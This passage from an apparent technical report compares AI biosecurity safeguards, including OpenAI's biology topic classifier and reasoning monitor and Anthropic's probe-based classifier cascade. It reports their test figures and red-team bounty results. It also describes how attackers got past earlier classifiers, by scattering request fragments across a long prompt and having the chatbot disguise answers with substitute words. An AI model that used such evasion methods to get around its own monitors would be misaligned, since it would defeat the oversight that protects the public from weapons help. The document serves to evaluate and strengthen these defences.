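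Counting "controversial" as unsafe improves results on some test sets and worsens them on others. The report measures this with F1, which combines precision and recall. On five of seven English prompt benchmarks, the largest Qwen3Guard scored higher in this strict mode, by as much as 15 points (91.4 against 76.0 on Aegis). On the other two it scored 12 to 14 points lower, because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra catches. jang1563 found that counting "controversial" as flagged had also inflated Qwen3Guard's false alarms on biological answers. In a cascade, though, these false alarms only give the specialist more to check.

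However, a lower threshold only helps if dangerous text scores higher than harmless text, and in LatchBio's test of Shieldstral, dangerous text scored lower on average. The "controversial" verdict has a similar limit, because it marks text that two general models classified differently. If both classified a protocol as harmless, it stays "safe" even if a virologist would consider it dangerous.

Asking separately whether an exchange is about biology avoids the problem because the answer doesn't depend on detecting harm. Several general classifiers can take such a question. IBM lets developers give Granite Guardian their own criteria, and ShieldGemma judges text against a policy in the developer's prompt. *TRACE* (2026), which tests eighteen safety classifiers, notes that Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard also accepts user-defined risk categories. None of these developers claims that its classifier is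 good at recognising biology, and IBM warns that custom criteria require testing. In IBM's examples, each run checks one criterion, so the biology question would require a second run on every exchange.

The larger drawback is the amount of harmless biology then sent to the specialist. In the hypothetical million exchanges used earlier, 20,000 are about biology, and 30 of those are harmful. Suppose the general classifier gives a routed label to 60% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless biology, while a biology label covers 96% of both. As before, the specialist flags 83.8% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

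| | Escalate on an unsafe label | Escalate on a biology label |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the specialist reads | 218 | 19,200 |
| Harmful exchanges among them | 18 | 29 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 15 | 24 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 2 | 192 |

The biology label catches nine more harmful exchanges, but it also gives the specialist 88 times as much to read and blocks about 190 more harmless answers. The figure of 2 is probably too low, since a classifier is more likely to flag a harmless exchange as unsafe if another classifier has already done so. The table also leaves out questions about bombs and guns, which an unsafe label would send to the specialist as well. Whether catching nine more exchanges justifies the extra reading and blocked answers depends on how bad the missed exchanges could be. For help with a pandemic pathogen, most designers would probably accept the trade-off.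 The repaired pipeline routes by topic, as OpenAI's does, so it is no longer really label routing.

### How the specialists divide biology

General classifiers sort content by the kind of harm. OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy sorts it by how much practical help it gives, and with what. The company has published what it calls the most important parts, which are three classes:

- Biological weaponization covers help that OpenAI associates with real bioweapons work and that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
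- High-risk dual-use biology covers any help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, propagate, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a therapy.
- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations and overviews that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work or computational research, or to acquire materials for high-risk research.

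The classes determine who can get an answer. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponization requests and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. When it launched the agent in July 2025, the company was building a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed dual-use answers while still blocking weaponization. A label such as S9 couldn't support this arrangement, because most vaccine research enables no weapon and so falls outside S9.

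The published definitions leave a gap between high and low risk. Detailed laboratory help with something that doesn't replicate, such as an enzyme, is too practical for the low-risk class but falls outside the high-risk one. OpenAI's monitor determines which class, "if any", an answer falls into. Unless an unpublished part of the taxonomy covers the gap, an answer in it would presumably reach the user, which is the right result for most enzymes.

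BioGuard v4 divides biology more finely in training, but it returns only SAFE or UNSAFE, so a pipeline using it, unlike OpenAI's, can't apply different rules to different categories. jang1563 took the seven categories for its 56 rules from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. The model card doesn't list the rules or the categories, but the categories are probably the seven types of experiment in the 2012 and 2014 US rules, since the number matches. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that US oversight depends on the types of experiment and the biological agents involved. Categories made for reviewing experiments fit a question about a laboratory protocol better than one about shopping or software.

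### Six cases on the border

Some subjects fall under more than one category, so a pipeline needs a rule of precedence that determines which classifier's verdict counts. Others fall under none, so it also needs a default owner, the classifier that judges those exchanges. The table gives the likely owner of six border cases under three schemes, based on the published wording rather than on tests.

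| Case | Llama Guard 4, with S9 sent to the specialist | OpenAI's topic filter and three classes | BioGuard v4 behind a "bio-like" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxins | Specialist, if the text suggests a weapon | Monitor, but practical help may fit no class | Specialist |
| Poisoning in a self-harm conversation | General classifier, under S11 | Monitor, if the filter sees biology, but no class fits | General classifier |
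| Agricultural disease | Specialist, general classifier or nobody | Monitor | Specialist |
| Bare protein sequence | Nobody | Monitor, if the filter recognises the sequence | Specialist, if the test recognises it |
| Buying laboratory equipment | Nobody | Depends on the filter; may fit no class | Probably nobody |
| Code that handles genomes | Nobody | Depends on the filter; often between classes | Depends on the test |

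Toxins are chemical poisons made by living things, so they could fall under either biology or chemistry. This overlap doesn't matter for Llama Guard 4, whose S9 category covers both chemical and biological weapons, but it does matter when a company has separate specialists for the two fields. The company could send every poison that comes from an organism to the biology specialist, but a user might describe a toxin only by its chemistry. Sending such exchanges to both specialists and acting on the stricter verdict is safer, although their false alarms then add up. Neither rule would fill the gap in OpenAI's published classes. Practical help with a toxin falls outside the high-risk class because a toxin doesn't replicate, and including it would require changing the definition of that class, even if the monitor already reads the exchange.

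Someone who mentions wanting to die and then asks about a poisonous plant needs a careful, supportive answer and perhaps a crisis line. Llama Guard 4 has a self-harm category, S11, and so do OpenAI's endpoint and Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's "Dangerous Content" combines suicide with weapons, so a routing table based on that label would send this conversation to the biology specialist. Topic routing might do the same, because the question is about a plant. The specialist would find no bioweapon and clear the answer. A self-harm flag should therefore always stand, even if the specialist clears the answer. This rule only works if the general model raises the flag, and self-harm instructions have the second-lowest AUPRC of OpenAI's thirteen categories, at 0.673. The amount of conversation each classifier receives also matters. BioGuard v4 takes a single exchange, cut off at 512 tokens, so it would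 miss a remark about dying from several messages earlier unless the pipeline added it.

The label for agricultural disease depends on how the general classifier interprets the harm. It could label a plan to infect a neighbour's cattle as a biological weapon (S9), violence toward animals (S1) or a property crime (S2), and only S9 leads to the specialist. A vet's question about the same disease would get no label. OpenAI's high-risk class, by contrast, covers any meaningful practical help with growing crop and livestock pathogens, because they replicate. That includes much ordinary veterinary research. OpenAI based its taxonomy on a threat model that focuses on severe harm and uses a respiratory virus as its example, so its monitor may treat wheat rust more leniently than the wording suggests. A rule that sends any exchange about a pathogen to the specialist, even when the general classifier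 has labelled it a crime, would ensure that the specialist reviews it. The specialist's policy would still have to define how much harm to farming counts as severe.

A bare protein sequence is a string of letters, one for each amino acid, with no words for a general classifier to recognise. A biology filter may or may not identify it. The classifier that quanshu01 describes in *BioSafe-Guard* doesn't cover bare sequences. It reads requests to design a protein and flags those that ask for a toxin, so that a service can decline before it generates a sequence. quanshu01 trained it on 600 prompts, half of them requests for toxins, all built from one template filled with entries from a protein database. The training included no requests in another language, as role-play or spread over several messages. quanshu01 also states that the classifier can't tell whether a sequence is actually toxic, and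 treats sequence screening as a separate task. Bare sequences should therefore go by default to a sequence-screening program, which compares them with known toxins and pathogens. Ordinary code can spot a long run of amino-acid letters and send it there before any language classifier reads it.

Laboratory equipment is mostly legal and ordinary, and a request to compare prices on incubators matches no general category. OpenAI's illicit/violent category includes "procuring a weapon", and Qwen3Guard has similar wording about acquiring weapons, but neither describes this request. OpenAI's taxonomy excludes help with acquiring materials for high-risk research from its low-risk class, but its high-risk class doesn't mention acquisition. A separate OpenAI policy says that ChatGPT agent shouldn't carry out transactions for regulated goods, which wouldn't apply to most incubators. A purchase becomes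 worrying mainly because of what the user asked before, so the most useful rule would be based on the conversation. Once the specialist has found high-risk content in a conversation, it could handle everything that follows by default, including shopping requests, while other customers could buy incubators without an extra check.

Code that works with genomes can look like any other programming. Llama Guard 4's one category about code, S14, covers abuse of the computer that runs it, such as denial-of-service attacks. A script that counts the genes in a file gives practical help with computational research, so it isn't low-risk by OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't help anyone design or modify an organism. The classifier may also not see the evidence that code concerns biology. When a model calls outside tools, OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks what the model sends to a tool and what comes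 back, but not the tool's name or description. It could therefore miss that a harmless-looking string of letters is going to a tool named for editing viral genomes. Sending every exchange that uses a biological tool to the specialist would catch this, but it would also escalate much of bioinformaticians' daily work. The Frontier Model Forum already lists blocking legitimate scientific queries among the drawbacks of automated monitoring.

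Sending all unlabeled traffic to the specialist by default would close all these gaps, but most traffic has no label, so the specialist would have to read nearly everything. This default is practical only if an earlier step filters out unrelated traffic such as recipes, essays and holiday plans, which requires a test for the subject of an exchange.

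## Routing by subject: OpenAI's biology filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI has applied a subject test to ChatGPT agent since the product launched in July 2025. A topical classifier sends anything it identifies as biology to a reasoning monitor, which allows or blocks the answer according to its category in a threat taxonomy.

OpenAI runs these checks on all of the agent's traffic. In each turn of a conversation, they cover the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final output. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise "the paper I saved yesterday". The message contains no biology, so the topical classifier should clear it. If the paper is about influenza vaccines, the summary will contain biology, and the classifier will escalate it to the monitor when it checks the final output. If the classifier checked only the user's message, the summary would go out without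 reaching the monitor.

In August 2025 OpenAI began using the same two models on GPT-5, where they cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The monitor backs up the chat model's own training. On difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-related doctorates, ChatGPT agent gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time without the monitor, and gpt-5-thinking did so 92.1% of the time. On a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic, the figures were 96.9% and 95.7%. The monitor has to catch the unsafe answers, which the agent gave to about one in eight of the difficult prompts.

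### How OpenAI tested the two models

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on prompts and answers chosen to resemble real traffic, each with a synthetic label of "biological" or "non-biological". The company then picked a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95 and accepted the resulting precision.

OpenAI built a deliberately hard set of examples for the monitor, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand and calibrated their judgements against one another.

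| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to tell apart | Biology from everything else | Weaponization and dual-use help with real uplift from other biology |
| Test data | Resembles ordinary traffic | Past misses and borderline cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | Biology experts, by hand |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

"Synthetic" presumably means that another model assigned the labels. If so, the recall of 0.960 measures only agreement with that model, and any content that both models miss, such as a protein sequence with no explanation, counts as correctly cleared.

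A precision of 0.647 means that about 35 of every 100 answers the monitor flagged were acceptable. The share of acceptable answers that it flagged is a different quantity, and it depends on h, the share of test examples that were harmful:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × h / (1 − h)

If half the examples were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the acceptable ones. If a quarter were, it wrongly flagged 15%. OpenAI doesn't give h, the harmful share. All the examples were hard by design, so neither figure applies to a student's coursework. The two 2025 cards don't report the monitor's false positive rate on ordinary biology, the figure that matters most to ordinary users. OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

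The GPT-5 card repeats all these figures. OpenAI did not retest the two models for GPT-5, reasoning that they were the same ones that protected ChatGPT agent. That is a good reason not to retest the topical classifier, since a question about cells is about biology whichever chat model receives it, but a weaker reason not to retest the monitor, which judges the chat model's answers. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to give "safe completions", which stay within policy without necessarily refusing, so its answers may fall near the policy boundary more often than those of a model that just refuses. The monitor's recall and precision on such answers could be higher or lower than the 2025 figures.

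### Why the subject is easier to judge than the harm

In OpenAI's tests, synthetic labels were good enough for identifying whether a text was about biology, but labeling harm required biology experts, who had to reconcile their judgements. Harm is harder to judge from the text alone than subject usually is, because it depends partly on who is asking and how the answer fits into a longer project.

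The subject is also harder to hide than a bad purpose, because an answer that helps with a biological project normally has to contain some biology. A check on the final output can therefore catch an exchange whose question did not reveal the subject, although code and bare sequences are still difficult to check for the reasons given earlier.

A topical classifier also needs less upkeep. When OpenAI redraws the line between low-risk and high-risk work, it has to revise the monitor's policy, but it can leave the topical classifier as it is, because that classifier only detects whether the subject is biology.

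The F1 scores of 0.834 and 0.730 are poor evidence that the subject is easier to judge, because the monitor faced a far harder test. The classifier's precision suggests that even the subject has unclear boundaries. The cards give no examples of what it wrongly escalated, but questions about sourdough starter, houseplants or headache tablets could plausibly be counted as biology or not.

Topic routing escalates every biology student's questions to the monitor, including a nursing student's question about antibiotics and a pupil's homework on peas. Most of these users will notice nothing, or perhaps a short delay. OpenAI pays to run a reasoning model on a great deal of harmless text, and each check carries a small risk of blocking something harmless. That risk falls mainly on students, doctors and researchers, because people who never ask about biology avoid it almost entirely.

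### What happens after a verdict

If the monitor places an answer in a forbidden class, OpenAI blocks it. The GPT-5 card describes two ways to time the check for developers who use the model through OpenAI's API (its programming interface). If the system has already flagged a user, OpenAI may hold back the output until the monitor confirms that it contains nothing harmful. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model is still writing and interrupt it. Holding back the output keeps the user from seeing any part of a harmful answer, but adds a delay. Interrupting avoids that delay, but the user may already have read the opening lines.

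The API also makes it harder to know who is asking, because a developer's app may serve thousands of people through one OpenAI account. With GPT-5, OpenAI therefore introduced a safety_identifier field, in which developers can send an identifier for each end user. If one person keeps asking for harmful biological information, OpenAI can reject all of that person's future requests without blocking the app's other users. When OpenAI detects repeated requests of this kind, it recommends that the developer use the field and may revoke access if the developer declines.

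If OpenAI finds signs that a developer is trying to bypass its biological safeguards, it can withhold output until the monitor has finished, suspend the account or have staff review it. It may also ask for payment or identity details before giving access to the models. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of the text their models generate, but OpenAI still screens that text for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it detects.

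OpenAI separately scans for accounts that break its usage policies over time. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, decide whether to ban a user, and OpenAI has measures against people who return under new accounts. In extreme cases it may notify the police. The company tested this process on two days of traffic from its red teamers, the testers it recruits to attack its safeguards. The process sent every red teamer active on those days to human review, and staff banned all their accounts. This was an easy test because red teamers spend their sessions asking for dangerous material. Someone who asks three such questions during months of ordinary coursework would be harder to find.

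By 2026 OpenAI had added steps short of a ban. According to its card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, move it to a stricter blocking configuration, or invite the user to apply for vetted access. A flag can also change how the chat model behaves in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to be able to apply a stricter refusal boundary, covering more dual-use risks, to users flagged as potentially high risk.

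These measures matter because OpenAI is less concerned about a single harmful answer than about the sustained help an attacker would need. Frequent refusals and the threat of a ban are meant to make getting that help impractical. Account-level review therefore has to connect flags across days or weeks, which a monitor that judges one answer at a time can't do alone.

### Vetted access

A virologist at a vaccine company may need help that the monitor blocks for the public. OpenAI announced a vetted access programme alongside ChatGPT agent. The GPT-5 system card called it the Life Science Research Special Access Program, and OpenAI has since developed it into Trusted Access for Biology Research. Applicants have to satisfy OpenAI about their biosafety and security controls and their intended use of the model.

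The monitor's classes make this possible without a separate pipeline. Approval changes which classes of answer a user may receive:

| Class of answer | General public | Vetted organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual-use biology | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk dual-use biology | No | Yes, for approved work |
| Biological weaponization | No | No |

Monitoring continues for approved users. A stolen or misused account would not give access to everything, although high-risk dual-use help is also valuable to an attacker.

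The biology programme is for organisations. In OpenAI's equivalent programme for cybersecurity, individuals can also apply by verifying their identity. A graduate student whose university hasn't enrolled, or a biologist working alone, apparently has to work within the public limits.

### How the design changed in 2026

The next cards to describe the two tiers in detail did so for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a topical classifier checks whether content relates to cybersecurity, and a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard classifies the answer using a cyber threat taxonomy, which also has low-risk dual-use, high-risk dual-use and plainly harmful classes. The card has a section on cyber safeguards but none on biological safeguards.

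OpenAI acted on verdicts differently in cybersecurity, however. For GPT-5.4, it blocked high-risk messages mainly on services where it had agreed not to keep customers' data and the user wasn't in the vetted access programme. Where it did keep data, it monitored usage and acted against malicious accounts afterwards. The same two-tier design can therefore support blocking or later enforcement, depending on how quickly harm could follow and what evidence the company can keep.

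OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again describes both tiers for cybersecurity but covers biological safeguards in a few short paragraphs. It reports that a "safety reasoning classifier" identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks in expert testing, and that the final configuration blocked the serious ones OpenAI had verified. It doesn't mention a topical classifier for biology, but one was almost certainly still running, since the GPT-5.6 card refers to an updated version of the topical classifiers "used in GPT-5.5 and prior releases".

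The GPT-5.6 card again describes the system in full. A single design now covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it applies to all conversations with the three models. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added topical classifiers that read the chat model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. These run alongside the updated topical classifiers, and content goes to the safety reasoner if any classifier flags it.

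This applies the either-flags rule to escalation instead of blocking, so the extra false alarms only increase the amount of content the safety reasoner has to check. OpenAI hasn't reported how much the combination improved recall. Luna has only the updated topical classifiers.

OpenAI also introduced a second kind of activation classifier for Sol and Terra that looks for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If it finds them, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then either resumes the text or blocks the rest. This is a compromise between holding back every answer and interrupting late. It is also a form of suspicion routing, which OpenAI uses only for higher-risk cases, in addition to the topic routing that covers every conversation.

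The GPT-5.6 card gives clearer examples of the dual-use help that the system withholds from the public, including troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. The toxin example partly fills the gap in the classes that OpenAI published in 2025.

*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI is still preparing for a model that reaches that level in biology. The chat model changed more than the monitor did. OpenAI tested its models, without the monitor, on a fixed set of attack prompts about high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's low score is unsurprising because the prompts came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Still, Sol needed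 the monitor and the other safeguards around it for nearly all its protection against such attacks, while Astra could refuse most of them without that help.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September, refused 85.8% and 73.8% of the same prompts, so they leave more for the monitor to catch than Astra does. Both use the GPT-5.6 safeguards, as do the updated versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released in August.

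### What OpenAI no longer publishes

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the recall of both tiers together. The system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology content in its test set overall, 87.7% when judging prompts and 89.7% when judging answers. The test set, which experts validated, combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's own investigations, and synthetic examples.

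A combined figure is more useful in one respect than the separate ones from 2025, because it counts what the topical classifiers fail to escalate. It can't show whether the pipeline has improved since 2025, because the test data also changed. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs comparably to the one for GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5.5 card gives no figures for its biology monitor.

The three recalls also suggest that when the system misses a prompt, it is much more likely than average to miss the answer too. This inference assumes that "overall" means the system caught the prompt, the answer or both, and that the percentages refer to the same conversations. In that case, the system missed both in 5.2% of conversations, whereas independent misses would give 0.123 × 0.103, or about 1.3%.

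OpenAI trains the chat model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The monitor's checks on a prompt and on its answer aren't separated in this way.

| Launch | What the card describes for biology | Figures for the biology pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Topical classifier and reasoning monitor | Recall, precision and F1 for each |
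| GPT-5, August 2025 | The same two models | The same figures |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 2026 | No section on biological safeguards | None |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A "safety reasoning classifier" | None |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Several topical classifiers and a safety reasoner | Recall of the whole pipeline |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same design as GPT-5.6 | Performance of the whole pipeline |

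The most important omission from the GPT-5.6 figures is precision. Recall alone can't show whether a safeguard is any good, since a system that blocked every answer about biology would have 100% recall. The figures also aren't broken down by tier, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining misses are content that no topical classifier escalated or content that the safety reasoner judged acceptable. OpenAI keeps some details in an internal report because they could help attackers. That is a fair reason not to reveal which tier is weaker, but it is hard to see how an overall precision figure would help anyone get past the system.

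Outside tests give some idea of how often the system refuses harmless requests. SecureBio ran its BioTIER benchmark on Astra with safeguards in place. According to the Astra card, the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. If SecureBio used the benchmark's 144 harmless prompts, Astra wrongly refused about seven of them, and Sol one or two. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best-performing models correctly refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts, but those prompts may not match the requests behind the 82.9%.

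BioTIER counts the chat model's own refusals together with blocks by the safeguards, so these results don't isolate the monitor's effect. Some of the extra refusals probably come from Astra itself. In OpenAI's tests of the chat models alone, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

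## Routing by suspicion of harm: Anthropic's classifier cascade

Both stages of Anthropic's cascade screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The first stage passes exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute but is no more specialized. OpenAI's topical classifier escalates biology exchanges whether or not they are harmful, while Anthropic's first stage escalates only exchanges that score above a threshold for harm. A company that uses Anthropic's design still needs a separate general classifier for hate, self-harm and other harms outside CBRN.

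The cascade grew out of a system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the answer. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, that version also refused far more than later ones. An improved version, trained on chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

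### Reading the answer with its conversation

Neither of the 2025 classifiers read the whole exchange, and attackers found two ways to exploit this. They scattered harmless-looking pieces of a request through a long prompt, and the chatbot put them together only while answering. They also had the chatbot disguise its answer with substitute words whose meaning was clear only from the prompt, so a classifier that saw only the answer could mistake it for something innocent.

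In the system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, a single exchange classifier replaces the separate prompt and answer classifiers. It scores the prompt by itself, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes, each time in the context of the conversation. Caching limits the computation this takes by letting the classifier reuse its earlier work on the conversation. The researchers didn't need a special training method because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But the change increased the computation the safeguards required by half, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

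Disguises also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers tested two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. This did little to reassure them, because the large difference suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### How the probe works

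The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which replaced a small language model that had used most of the earlier cascade's compute.

As a chatbot processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. The probe joins the lists from all layers into a single list, ψ, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For token t, the score is:

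z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score is a logit, which converts to a probability of harm of 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)). Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost for an open Google model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on that model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many. The weights only make sense for the activations of one particular chatbot, so each new model needs its own probe.

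A score for a single token is unreliable, because one odd word can produce a spike. In training, Anthropic therefore averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the spike does no harm. If all sixteen score 1, the average is 1, and the probe treats the passage as more likely harmful than not. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead:

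s_t = a × z_t + (1 − a) × s_(t−1)

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the influence of older tokens fades. The system then has to store only one number between tokens, not the last sixteen scores.

Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph, with only one becoming dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that opening, because the same words appear under both labels. Anthropic instead weights the error at each token in proportion to e to the power of its smoothed logit. A token with a logit of 2 then counts about 150 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the harmless opening low, but a large one for a confident alarm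 anywhere in a harmless exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on recorded jailbreak attempts. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks the probes missed, and using both reduced it most. The best probe used every layer and missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters less when the probe only escalates requests for further checking.

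### From escalation to a final score

The probe scores every exchange while the chatbot is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, a separate model fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, which reads the text. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If z_final is above a further threshold, the system blocks the rest of the answer.

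The weights determine when the external classifier can overrule the probe. With a final threshold of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the external classifier's logit must be below −1.22 times the probe's (0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22). This means the external classifier must assign a probability of harm below about 23% to clear a mildly suspicious exchange with a probe logit of 1, and below 1% to clear a highly suspicious one with a probe logit of 4.

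Anthropic tested the system for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored real traffic without affecting users' answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The probe's threshold for suspicion was low, and much of the 5.5% was presumably ordinary science, given how the probe treats harmless scientific requests.

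Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all queries that were refused, including any harmful ones, so the rate of wrong refusals should be slightly lower.

### Why the probe is a good partner

Averaging two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose that each score contains an error with variance σ² and that the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then:

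σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance if ρ is 0.9, but 25% if ρ is 0.5. These values are illustrative, but they show why a weaker classifier that fails on different exchanges can be more useful than a stronger one that fails on the same ones.

Anthropic's probe has this advantage because its scores correlate less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores do with each other. External classifiers are language models that read the same text after similar training, so wording that causes one to misclassify a request will often do the same to another. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples but reads the chatbot's activations. The chatbot has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer, so its activations may reflect some of the request's real meaning even when the text looks innocent.

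Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. The lower correlation is consistent with both explanations but proves neither, because any two classifiers of different types might make different mistakes.

### Escalating only uncertain scores

Anthropic's cascade escalates everything its probe scores above a single threshold. Google DeepMind's cascade routes on uncertainty, so it escalates only what its probe scores between two thresholds. The probe clears or blocks everything else by itself.

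On traffic like Anthropic's, letting the probe block exchanges outright would save very little computing power. If it blocked as many as the whole system now flags, 500 in a million, the external classifier would read 54,500 exchanges instead of 55,000, a saving of less than 1%. The more useful gain would be speed, because the system could stop an obviously harmful answer at once.

In return, a biologist whose harmless question gets a very high probe score would be blocked without a second check, and the probe gives more false alarms on harmless science. Anthropic's weighted average still lets the external classifier clear such a question if it is confident enough. For a biology pipeline, that protection seems worth more than a 1% saving.

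Routing on uncertainty also misses attacks that the first stage confidently labels safe. The lightweight text classifiers mislabeled most jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources this way.

### How well Anthropic's systems resisted attack

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems: their own implementation of the 2025 design, an exchange classifier alone, the cascade of two language models, and the final cascade with a probe. They paid outside testers to find a single attack that worked on eight CBRN questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Language models graded the answers against lists of expected details.

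| System | Relative compute | Refusals in production | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Vulnerabilities found / queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 | 13 / 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 | 5 / 569,000 |
| Final cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 | 1 / 198,000 |

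The saving in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the 2025 design, which in the original paper added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Multiplying the two gives about 0.8% added compute, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table. The cascade of two language models refused fewer queries than the final system. These rates come from different periods and sometimes different chatbots, so small differences may not mean much. Still, there is no sign that adding the probe made wrong refusals rarer.

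The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking implies, because the final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. If the final system were only as robust as the cascade of two language models, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the 2025 design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates make the simplifying assumption that discoveries are independent.

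Anthropic also changed the tests for the two cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes should have made attacks easier to develop, so the cascades may be better than the comparison suggests.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here is an attack that gets the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers had found four against the 2025 design, reporting an average of 27 hours for each, and one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours.

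Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks against the cascade of two language models either. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depended partly on who was attacking and what tools they had. The paper gives no separate results from such experts for the final system.

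Later evidence is consistent with this. Anthropic's 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports on an automated attack system that the company tested against three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The system was compared with the best human bounty submission on eight questions for each classifier. It won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

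According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute also appears to be much better than the company's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. A thousand hours of bounty testing is still useful evidence about ordinary attackers, but much weaker evidence about a skilled team with automated tools.

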